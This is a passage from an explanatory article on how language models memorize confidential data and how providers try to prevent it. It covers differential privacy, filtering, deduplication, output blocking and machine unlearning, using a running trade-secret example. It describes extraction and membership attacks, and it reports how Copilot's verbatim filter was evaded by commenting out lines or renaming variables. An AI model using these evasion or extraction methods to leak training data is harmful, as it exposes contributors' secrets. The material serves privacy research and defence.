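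Sinha and McKenna recommend user-level protection when developers can tell which data belongs to which user, as they usually can with chat logs. User-level protection would be a real improvement for Dana, but it would not solve Halden's problem, as the calculation for twenty users showed.

Ramesh and colleagues' tests partly support the claim about repeated facts. They had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked each statement against Wikipedia. On AI topics, most of them newer than GPT-2, the original article supported 43% of VaultGemma's statements and 28% of GPT-2's. VaultGemma must have learned some of this in private training, although general improvements in language models may explain part of the gap. On newer science articles, both models scored about 39%. Private models also tended to invent details they hadn't learned. A competitor who asked such a model about the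 primer might get three plausible but wrong numbers.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, later tested memorization of repeated text. They point out that Google's random samples probably consisted mostly of passages that appeared only once, which models rarely memorize. They chose about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

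Diwan and colleagues couldn't inspect VaultGemma's training data, so they don't know whether it contained every passage or how often each one appeared. Some passages may also have been predictable. But in one case, the model received the first half of a long string of random-looking characters and correctly produced the second half, which is practically impossible to guess. This doesn't contradict Google's guarantee, which applies to each copy of a repeated sequence separately.

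## What stops a model from repeating confidential content?

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, regardless of its content. Developers of large models mostly use less demanding measures that act on the content itself. They leave some documents out of training, remove repeated text from the rest, and block certain outputs once the model is in use.

### Leaving documents out of training

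*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) starts from the premise that a model can't memorize text it never saw. If a provider drops Dana's whole chat before training, nobody can extract the chat from the model or detect it with a membership test. Dropping the chat therefore protects both Dana and the content, whereas redaction removes only the recipe and leaves the rest of her message in the training data. But the chat may still be in the log unless the provider has agreed to keep nothing, and her colleagues' chats still contain the recipe.

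The simplest rule excludes data by source, as OpenAI does by default for business accounts. The software only has to check the account type and doesn't need to recognise a recipe. The rule would keep all twenty-one chats out of training if every engineer used Halden's account, but it would miss any chat from a personal account.

Excluding data by content requires a filter. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested one that was meant to keep a model ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. It worked in steps:

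1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. Software kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of them.
3. The strict version of the filter discarded all the others. In a milder version, a classifier checked some of them and kept the harmless ones.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On questions about the removed subject, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On other subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning made models reproduce novels they had stored,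 but it can't recover text that was excluded from a model's training.

This filter suits Halden poorly because it removes a whole subject rather than a single fact. To protect the primer this way, the provider would have to drop every chat containing two words from a list such as "primer", "cure" and "additive". That would catch most of Halden's chats, however the engineers phrased them, but the model would also lose much of its knowledge of paint. The provider would need similar lists for all its other customers' secrets. Halden could supply a narrower list, but doing so would tell the provider roughly what the secret is.

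Exclusion also controls only what a model learns in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A chatbot that can search the web or a shared folder could find the recipe there and repeat it, even if it didn't learn it in training.

### Removing repeated text

Removing duplicate passages from training data makes a model less likely to repeat that data. Developers also do it partly because it lowers the cost of training and improves models. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated text from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for exact passages from the training data. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model trained on deduplicated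 data reproduced about a twentieth as much training text as one trained on the original data.

Deduplication would help Halden a great deal if all twenty-one engineers had pasted in the same page of a laboratory report, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model never repeats the page. One copy would remain, and models occasionally memorize text they have seen once.

The results for identity are mixed. Kandpal and colleagues tried three membership tests on text their models generated. All three did little better than guessing on passages that occurred once in the training data. But one test, which compares the model's probabilities with a second model's, worked almost as well on the model trained on deduplicated data as on the ordinary one. The model trained on deduplicated data repeated far less, but an attacker could still recognise much of what it did repeat as training data.

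Deduplication also changes who is at risk. If the software keeps Dana's copy of the page and removes her colleagues' twenty copies, her chat becomes the only source of the recipe in the training data, and the other copies no longer help hide her as a source.

### Why reworded recipes get through

Developers look for near-copies as well as exact copies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes software that removes identical text, runs a rough search for similar documents, and then checks each pair of candidates by counting how many edits would turn one into the other.

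The rough search usually relies on a method called MinHash. It cuts each text into short overlapping runs and estimates what share of them two texts have in common:

similarity = runs that occur in both texts ÷ different runs that occur in either

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), for example, uses runs of five tokens and treats two texts as near-duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.8.

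Suppose Dana writes "Our new primer cures in 40 minutes at 80 °C with 3.2% of the additive", and a colleague writes the same sentence with "using" instead of "with". If we count words rather than tokens, each sentence has 15 words and therefore 11 five-word runs. The changed word appears in five of those runs, so the sentences share six of the 16 distinct runs between them. That one change lowers their similarity to 0.375, far below the threshold.

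Some pairs of documents just below the similarity threshold are flagged, and some just above it are missed. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a large collection of mathematical text, gives the chance that its software flags two documents with similarity S as 1 − (1 − S¹³)²⁰.

| Similarity | Chance that the software flags the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.7% |
| 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.375 | About 1 in 17,000 |

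One changed word matters much less in a long document. But the Halden chats differ by far more than one word, and "a bit over three percent" shares no run of words with "3.2% of the additive".

Models can still learn from texts that deduplication software treats as different. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wrote 100 sequences of about 100 tokens and hid ten versions of each in a collection of books. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and tested whether they could detect the original sequences.

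| What the training data contained | AUC of the membership test |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Replacing four evenly spaced tokens was enough to get a copy past software that removes exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In the Pile, almost 30% of the repeated sequences also had a near-copy with at most four tokens replaced. Shilov and colleagues measured detection and showed that near-copies reinforce each other. This should also make their shared content easier to extract, but the researchers didn't try to extract it.

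Their versions were also still recognisably the same sentence. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, true paraphrases push the weights in the same direction during training, much as exact copies do. If that holds for short technical facts, a stronger model would treat Halden's twenty-one chats more like twenty-one copies, while the deduplication software would still treat them as unrelated.

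Software can also compare texts by meaning, using numerical summaries that a language model produces. This would probably group some of Halden's chats, but chats in which two engineers mention the recipe while asking about different faults might still look unrelated. Even perfect deduplication would leave one chat containing the recipe. In the earlier example, where each chat had a 20% chance of teaching the model the recipe, cutting twenty-one chats to one would lower the total risk from 99% to 20%.

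### Blocking exact matches

A provider can also check answers before users see them. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an option to block suggestions that match public code over roughly 150 characters. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a stricter filter to test what this approach can achieve. Before the model adds each token, the filter checks whether the last ten tokens, including the new one, would match a stored run from the training data. If they would, the model has to choose a different token.

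The filter guarantees that the model never outputs a stored run of ten tokens, but little else. Ippolito and colleagues asked Copilot for a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, and the filter blocked it. When they put a comment symbol in front of each line of the prompt, or translated the variable names into French, Copilot produced the whole function in the new style.

Copilot's output sometimes got past its filter without any effort by the user, because the capital letters, spaces or spelling had changed. Under the stricter filter, GPT-Neo models often changed a word or punctuation mark about every ten tokens and otherwise continued the memorized text. Many of these cases were lists of numbers, which is a problem for keeping a recipe secret. "3.2% additive, 80 °C, 40 min" contains all of Halden's secret but probably doesn't match anything the engineers wrote.

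The filter needs a searchable copy or a fingerprint of a text to block it. Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored phrase but occasionally reports a phrase that isn't there. For the 800 GB Pile, the table takes up 40.5 GB if it includes every run of ten tokens, and 1.6 GB if it leaves out runs that occur only once. The model is unlikely to have memorized the runs left out, but they could include Halden's recipe, because each engineer worded it differently.

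The fingerprint also creates a risk. A thief couldn't read Dana's message from the table but could use it to check guesses. Someone who knew her wording but not her numbers could try all 72,000 combinations in moments, leaving only the right one and perhaps a few false matches.

The filter can also expose Dana without any theft. Suppose Halden asks the chatbot to repeat the draft it found on her laptop, and the chatbot keeps changing a word at the same points. That suggests the draft is in the protected text, so Halden can use the filter as a membership test. The filter also stops working once people can download the weights, because they can run the model without it.

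### Comparing the model with one that never saw the secret

A filter for exact matches needs a list of forbidden strings. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, instead compare a model's answers with those of a model that had no access to the protected work. They call their condition *near access-freeness*. A model meets it if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every answer y:

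p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

- **p(y | x)** is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x.
- **safe_C(y | x)** is the probability that a model trained without access to C gives the same answer.
- **k** is the permitted difference in bits. If k = 1, the model can be at most twice as likely as the safe model to give an answer. If k = 10, it can be about a thousand times as likely.

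This comparison makes sense for copyright because the law allows accidental similarity. For example, it allows an author to write a poem identical to one they have never read.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much computation, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves and train one model on each. If a work is in only one half, the other model is safe for that work because it was trained without it. The combined model gives each possible answer the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales these up so that they add to 100%.

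Suppose only Dana's chat contains the recipe. The model trained on her half gives it to a competitor 50% of the time, and the other model does so one time in a billion. If the two models otherwise agree, the combined model gives the recipe about two times in a billion, which corresponds to k = 1.

The method fails if both halves contain the secret, and the chance that a random split puts all twenty-one of Halden's chats into the same half is about one in a million. Vyas and colleagues extend the method to repeated works by splitting the data into more parts. With twenty-two parts, at least one would contain none of the chats, but each model would train on less than 5% of the data. The provider would also have to know how many chats contained the recipe.

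Near access-freeness gives Dana little protection. It limits each answer but not what the weights contain, so Vyas and colleagues accept that a model could store its whole training set and still comply. They also note that leaking a few bits about a person can seriously violate their privacy, whereas leaking a few bits of a novel is unlikely to infringe copyright.

### From copyrighted prose to secret numbers

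Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, object that tests like this are a poor fit for copyright in both directions. The tests are too strict because copyright protects only original expression. Anyone may reuse the facts, ideas and procedures in a protected work. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), for instance, the US Supreme Court let one author explain a bookkeeping system that another had published. Some uses of the expression itself, such as parody, are also lawful. But a model that has to behave as if it had never read a book can't pass on even the book's facts.

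The tests are also too lenient, because protected expression can reach a model through other works. Elkin-Koren and colleagues use the example of Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained only on the portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright without access to the photograph.

The first objection doesn't apply to Halden, which wants to keep a curing schedule secret. A curing schedule is a procedure, and copyright leaves procedures free for everyone to use. The second objection becomes more serious, because an expert could list the portraits that use Goldsmith's photograph, but nobody has identified which chats by twenty colleagues contain the recipe.

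Another problem is that a value of k that protects a novel could still expose a secret as short as Halden's recipe. A model that has never seen a particular page of a novel has practically no chance of writing it, so the risk stays negligible even when multiplied by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. A model that has never seen the recipe could still pick it from the 72,000 candidates by luck. With k = 10, the limit on that probability rises to 1.4%, and with k = 16 it rises to 91%.

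The limit also applies to each answer separately. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness with a very small k and still reveal its entire training set over many prompts. The recipe amounts to only about 16 bits, so at one bit per answer, seventeen answers could be enough in the worst case. Cohen also uses Vyas and colleagues' method to build a model that reproduces a work word for word when a user describes only its ideas. These proofs show that the definition alone can't rule out copying, but they use models designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may work well in many ordinary situations.

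Cohen's alternative is named after *clean-room design*, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what it should do, without seeing the original. The definition compares a user of the actual model with the same user in a clean room, where the model was trained without a given work or anything derived from it. If the user is careful enough that their probability of copying in the clean room is at most β, their probability of copying with the actual model must not exceed a chosen limit, κ.

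Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is *golden*, meaning that at most one item in it stems from any protected work. If δ = 0, the limit is:

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β

N is the number of protected works the dataset draws on. If ε = 1, N = 10,000 and β is one in a billion, the risk of copying any of those works is at most about 1 in 37,000. Cohen thinks a golden dataset with tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough for pre-training is hopeless.

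The golden condition suits Halden better than ordinary deduplication does, because it depends on where a text came from rather than how similar the wording is, and all twenty-one chats stem from the same laboratory work. Someone would still have to know that the chats share this source, and one chat could stay in the dataset. The clean room would also need a different rule about what may enter. In copyright cases, the engineers inside may receive the specification, but the primer's specification (40 minutes, 80 °C and 3.2%) is the confidential information.

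### Working out what the filter removed

Even if a provider found and excluded every chat about the primer, a capable model might work out the recipe by itself. This is more likely if the removed content can be inferred from the remaining data.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data. The company says this weakened the model's hacking skills, but that the model rivals top US models at coding (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

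A model that understands how programs work can also work out how to break them, so removing material about hacking can weaken that skill without eliminating it. If Moonshot had removed everything useful to a hacker, it would have ruined Kimi as a programmer.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter had an easier task, because their test asked for specific facts and their models were small. A model can't deduce the result of a laboratory experiment as easily as it can find a bug. Even so, the filtered models often scored higher after training on deliberately false biology. The team suspects that the models had become familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test.

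Halden's recipe is between a fact and a skill. No model could deduce a random password, but a model could partly deduce the recipe, because chemistry limits which curing times, temperatures and concentrations make sense together. If a model trained on public textbooks could narrow the 72,000 candidates to six curing times, five temperatures and ten concentrations, 300 combinations would remain. A laboratory that tests ten a day could test them all in a month.

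If the chatbot helps a competitor in this way, it hasn't leaked anybody's chat, and the answer poses no risk to Dana. Near access-freeness would also allow the answer, because a model that had never seen Halden's chats would give the same advice.

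## Does unlearning remove a contributor's data or the knowledge in it?

Filtering can't help Dana if the provider has already trained a model on her chat. *Machine unlearning* is the usual name for methods that make a trained model forget something, but researchers use the term for two goals. Dana wants *data deletion*, which aims for a model that behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Halden needs *knowledge removal*, which aims for a model that can't supply certain information, whatever its source.

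Researchers who distinguish data deletion from knowledge removal disagree about which to call "unlearning". Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call data deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for knowledge removal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for data deletion. If a provider told Halden that its model had "unlearned" the primer, Halden would have to ask which of the two it meant.

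### As if the chat had never been there

Training involves chance, such as random starting weights and a random order of examples, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. No single set of weights is "the model without Dana's chat", and definitions of deletion therefore compare probabilities. *Exact unlearning* requires, for every set S of possible models:

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] = Pr[retrained model ∈ S]

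A provider can satisfy the definition of unlearning by replacing the model with one trained from scratch without the deleted records, but doing this for every deletion request would be far too expensive for a large model.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small gap between the two probabilities. They call their approximate form *certified removal*:

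e^−ε ≤ Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ÷ Pr[retrained model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε

If ε = 0, the unlearning is exact. If ε = 0.1, neither probability can be more than about 11% higher than the other. A looser version adds a small δ, as in differential privacy.

Even if unlearning brings a model's weights very close to those of a retrained model, they can still reveal that the deleted data was there. Suppose Dana's chat is the only one with a certain rare word, and a simple model has one weight for that word. Without her chat, the weight would be exactly zero. If the provider's deletion method leaves it at 0.001, anyone who sees that value can tell that her chat was in the training data.

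Guo and colleagues' method works on simple linear models. It estimates in one step what the weights would have been without the record, and random noise added during the original training hides the remaining error. The calculation needs a table with a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries.

A differentially private model already meets this definition for any one record, so the provider could answer Dana's request by doing nothing. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (*Machine Unlearning*, 2019) don't accept that as forgetting, because her chat would still have had a small effect on the weights. A small enough effect is fine if Dana only wants nobody to detect her chat, but it has to be zero if she objects to the provider using the chat at all.

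### Retraining one shard out of twenty

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning by limiting in advance how far each record's influence can spread. Suppose a provider has a million chats, and Dana's is in slice 31 of shard 7.

1. **Splitting:** The provider divides the chats into 20 shards of 50,000 and each shard into 50 slices of 1,000.
2. **Training:** It trains a separate model on each shard, starting with slice 1, then slices 1 and 2, and so on up to all 50. It saves a copy of the model before adding each slice.
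3. **Answering:** It combines the predictions of all 20 models, for example by averaging them.
4. **Deleting:** It goes back to the copy of model 7 that it saved before adding slice 31, and repeats the training from there without Dana's chat.

The other 19 models stay as they are. If each stage of training goes over its slices once, the provider has to repeat 31 + 32 + … + 50 = 810 passes over a slice. Training all 20 models from scratch would take 25,500 passes, so deleting the chat takes about 3.2% as many passes as a full retraining. It would take 5% if the chat were in the first slice and 0.2% if it were in the last.

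The disadvantage is that each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this layout on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. On a dataset of shopping records, it handled eight deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points, but sharding can't delete any of the data used to train that starting model.

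The savings also shrink when many people hold the same secret. If Halden's twenty-one chats are spread at random across the 20 shards, they will be in about 13 of them, and the provider will have to retrain all 13.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that divides its data by owner instead. Each owner trains a separate part of the model, and the operator can switch that part off without retraining. If all twenty-one of Halden's chats were in one part, switching it off would remove them together, but a chat from Dana's personal account would probably be in a different part.

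A provider can also record a training run and replay it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the other settings, then repeated the run with a blank in place of each deleted example. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, every number matched a separate run with the same deletions. The provider has to keep such a log from the start, and a replay has to begin before the first deleted example. If Halden's chats were scattered at random over one pass through the data, the provider would have to repeat about 95% of the pass on average.

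The log may also keep the deleted example's ID to mark the gap. This is harmless for Halden, since the text is gone, but Dana is less safe if someone can link the ID to her account.

### Twenty chats that nobody deleted

Even if the provider deletes Dana's chat perfectly, the model still learns the recipe from her twenty colleagues' chats, which remain in the training data.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes from which the provider deletes two circles and a star. The retrained model still recognises circles because many others remain, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars are left. Dana's chat is like one of the circles. In the earlier example, deleting one of twenty-one chats lowered the model's chance of learning the recipe by only 0.2 percentage points. When a record makes this little difference, leaving the model unchanged can be almost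 as good as perfect deletion.

For knowledge removal, Triantafillou and colleagues compare the result with a model trained without any example of the unwanted knowledge, including examples that nobody has identified. The provider would receive Dana's chat as a sample and have to produce a model like one trained on none of the twenty-one. Methods designed for data deletion can't be expected to do this. In an experiment that Triantafillou and colleagues cite, such methods failed badly when researchers identified only some of the corrupted records they wanted a model to forget.

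If the provider found and deleted all twenty-one chats, the model could still use general chemistry to narrow down the recipe, perhaps to the 300 combinations in the earlier example. To prevent that, the provider would have to remove some chemistry too, and decide how much. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget Stephen King" could cover his life, books, quotations or film adaptations. Similarly, "forget the primer" might cover only the three numbers, or also the fact that a primer that fast is possible.

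Data deletion can demand more than knowledge removal because it also covers general skills the model learned from the data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on worked mathematics problems. Even if the model is made to fail on those problems, deletion is incomplete if it keeps a general skill it learned from them that a model trained without them would lack. If Halden's chats made a chatbot better at advising on all kinds of coatings, deleting them should remove that improvement as well as the recipe.

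### Making an existing model forget

Most developers have neither sharded their training data nor logged every training step, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust a language model after training. These approximate methods take much less compute than retraining, but they don't guarantee that the data's influence is removed.

*Gradient ascent* reverses the usual training step, making the words of Dana's chat less likely to try to undo what the model learned from them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this quickly ruins the model. The updates don't shrink once the model has forgotten the text, so they keep changing the weights until the model produces gibberish.

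Their alternative adapts a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) uses only the worse answer, which here is the text to forget. It makes the same updates as gradient ascent, but multiplies each by a factor:

factor = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

Here r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting the developer chooses. With β = 1, the factor starts at 1. It falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as before and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely, so the updates shrink as the model forgets. In a test with biographies of invented authors, NPO gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of them, while earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

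*Representation misdirection* (RMU) trains a model so that text on a forbidden subject, such as biological weapons, produces internal values close to a fixed random pattern, according to *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025). The later parts of the model then receive little useful information.

| Method | What it changes | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | How likely the model is to produce particular text | Data deletion, by undoing the training on that text |
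| NPO | The same, with updates that fade | Data deletion, by imitating a retrained model |
| RMU | How the model processes text on a subject | Knowledge removal, whatever the source |

Researchers disagree about whether gradient ascent and NPO truly remove data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, classes both as attempts at true removal and RMU as suppression. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression too, because making a text less likely doesn't show that the model now resembles one retrained without it.

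The evidence favours Yoon and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent makes two models diverge if they learned the same data in different orders. After enough steps, they can't both match the same retrained model. The proof doesn't cover large language models, but it suggests that a provider can't undo the training on Dana's chat without accounting for when in training it happened.

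Triantafillou and colleagues also cite an experiment in which gradient ascent and NPO stopped a model from producing the target text but left it able to produce paraphrases. Making the original wording less probable made other wordings more probable, and some of those expressed the same content. In Halden's case, the model could stop writing "3.2%" but still readily write "a bit over three percent".

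Newer methods mostly try to limit how much unlearning damages the rest of the model. *BLADE* (2026) bounds its updates and stayed stable through four rounds of deletion in a test where its strongest competitor collapsed. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts small trainable parts and leaves the original weights unchanged. This protects the model's other abilities, but anyone who can remove those parts recovers the original model, including whatever it learned from Dana's chat.

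The information can also survive when a method does change the weights. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), Goel, Ritter and Gurevych found that simple tools could still read supposedly forgotten information from a model's internal values.

### Removal and suppression

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that much of this confusion comes from treating removal and *output suppression* as interchangeable. Output suppression keeps certain content out of a model's outputs without removing the model's ability to generate it. It includes filters around the model and most unlearning methods that adjust its weights.

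Suppression hides a model's answers, but the data still affects the weights, so it doesn't comply with a contributor's demand or a law that requires the provider to stop using a record. Suppression may still be needed after removal, because a model retrained without a certain phone number might generate that number from what it has learned about how phone numbers look. The model might also guess a person's state of health from data about similar people if the user's prompt includes a few details about that person.

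Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues give a real example: CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can draw something very like Mickey Mouse because its training data includes people's own photographs of the character. A company that deleted every official Disney image would still have this problem, just as Halden would still have the twenty other chats.

*Leak@k* (2025) measured how much supposedly forgotten information about invented authors appeared in the most revealing of 128 answers. The original model scored 0.886, and a model retrained without that information still scored 0.622. Since the authors don't exist, the retrained model was presumably guessing, and some of its guesses were close enough to count as leaks.

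Whether a person needs the data or the knowledge removed depends on their complaint. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues note that if the person didn't consent to the use of their data, removing it may be enough, even if the model can infer the same facts from data that others agreed to share. That could satisfy Dana but not Halden.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, add that users can reintroduce unlearned knowledge in the prompt. Suppose a developer perfectly deletes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, which it needs for animals such as zebras. If a user describes a tiger as a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. They conclude that even exact unlearning can't keep a capable model from using forbidden knowledge, so developers will still need to filter prompts and answers.

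This argument is strongest for concepts and skills that a model can rebuild from ordinary knowledge. It is weaker for arbitrary facts, because a competitor can't restore "3.2%" to the model without already knowing it. If the competitor pasted in a stolen page from Halden's laboratory, the model could help them use the recipe, but the leak would have happened outside the model. Shumailov and colleagues limit their claim to dangerous or otherwise forbidden content and exclude deletion for privacy.

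### What the old and new models reveal together

Deletion creates a second version of a model, and comparing the two versions can expose the deleted record. Suppose a supplier publishes the average additive concentration in 21 customers' primers as 3.00%. Halden, one of the customers, asks the supplier to delete its figure, and the average of the remaining 20 is 2.99%. Anyone who saw both averages can calculate that Halden's figure was 21 × 3.00 − 20 × 2.99 = 3.2%, even though the supplier removed it completely from the second average.

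Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, showed that a similar comparison works on machine-learning models. They trained an attack to recognise how a classifier's confidence in a record changes after the record is deleted. On one type of model, an ordinary membership test did no better than guessing, but the comparison reached an AUC of 0.89, so the deletion itself made the contributor detectable. The attack still worked when the provider deleted several records together. A commercial chatbot usually changes far more between versions than these small classifiers did, which could make the attack harder.

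Comparing versions can expose content as well. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned language models on a set of texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of them. Their attacker knows the first half of a deleted text and looks for the words that lost most probability:

score = p_after × (p_before ÷ p_after)^w

Suppose the old model assigns a probability of 0.1 to both "3.2%" and "5%" as the next words. The new model assigns 0.01 to "3.2%" and still assigns 0.1 to "5%". With w = 2, "3.2%" scores 1 and "5%" scores 0.1, so the attacker picks "3.2%", the right figure. The attacker couldn't have singled it out using the old model alone.

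| Share of deleted texts recovered in full | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

Deletion worked well against people who had only the new model. It helped attackers who had kept the old model, which is easy when anyone can download it. With a commercial chatbot, attackers would need to have saved its word probabilities before the deletion. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack on approximate unlearning that requires both sets of weights but none of the deleted text. Providers often keep both sets for audits and to undo changes, so a thief or an employee might have access to them.

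Unlearning can also expose the data of people who never requested deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls a very small number of records can request their deletion and reconstruct almost all the other records from the updated results, even when every deletion is exact.

Differential privacy reduces these risks, but without it, proving deletion creates a privacy risk too. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that a difference large enough to prove a record was deleted is also large enough to reveal that it was once there. If Dana could check that the provider had deleted her chat, Halden could use the same check to find out that she had sent it.

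The risk that comparing the old and new models will expose the recipe grows with the number of chats deleted. If only Dana's chat is deleted, both models can reproduce the recipe equally well, so comparing them reveals little about it. If Halden gets all twenty-one chats deleted, ordinary users are much less likely to obtain the three numbers from the new model, but anyone who kept the old one can compare the two to look for what changed.

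## Do unlearning tests tell the two kinds of removal apart?

If a provider announces that its model has forgotten Halden's primer, the evidence will probably be a benchmark score. Most benchmarks for language models have two sets of questions: a *forget set* about the material to be removed and a *retain set* about the material to be kept. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested their methods this way. But a model can fail every question about the primer whether the provider deleted the chats, removed the recipe, or trained the model not to answer.

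### Two hundred invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned a model on all the pairs, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same starting model on only the remaining authors. This *retrained reference model* shows how a model behaves if it never saw the deleted records.

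Their main measure is the truth ratio, which they calculate for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer

The researchers first reword the right answer, because training raises the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. They then divide the average probability of the wrong answers by the probability of the reworded right one. For example, if a model is asked how much additive Halden's primer contains and gives "3.2%" a probability of 0.5 and the wrong percentages an average of 0.05, the ratio is 0.1, so the model has clearly retained the answer. If every answer gets about 0.1, the ratio is about 1, and the right answer is no more probable than the wrong ones.

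Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's rather than with 1, because a model that never saw an author may still favour some of the right answers. They use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two distributions. If 40% of one model's ratios are below 0.5 and only 15% of the other's are, the gap at that point is 25 percentage points. The test turns the largest gap into a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. TOFU calls this p-value *forget quality*, and a high one is good.

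Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, and the scores for all four stayed below 0.05 when the task was to forget two authors. With more authors to forget, the models that scored well became unusable. A few months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 for two authors.

That result is weak evidence of near-perfect deletion, because two authors come with only 40 questions. By the formula in the TOFU paper, the two distributions could be about 30 percentage points apart before the p-value fell below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is just under 10 points. A model that produces random words can also score well, because it gives right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so its ratios can look like those of the reference. Maini and colleagues point this out and report a separate score for usefulness.

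Forget quality measures data deletion because it compares a model with one retrained without the deleted data. But in TOFU, all the information about an invented author is in that author's own records, so deleting the records also removes the knowledge. TOFU therefore can't show what happens when the two goals conflict, as they do when Dana's chat is deleted but her colleagues' twenty chats remain.

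### Wording, facts and traces

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real texts, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They give each unlearned model separate scores for three things that the owner of a text might want:

- **Verbatim text:** how closely the model's continuation of a deleted passage matches the original wording.
- **Knowledge:** how closely the model's answers to questions about the deleted text match the correct answers.
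- **Privacy leakage:** how well a membership test can tell that the deleted text was once in the training data.

The first two scores are about content confidentiality and the third is about identity privacy. The formula for the third is:

privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference model) ÷ AUC of reference model

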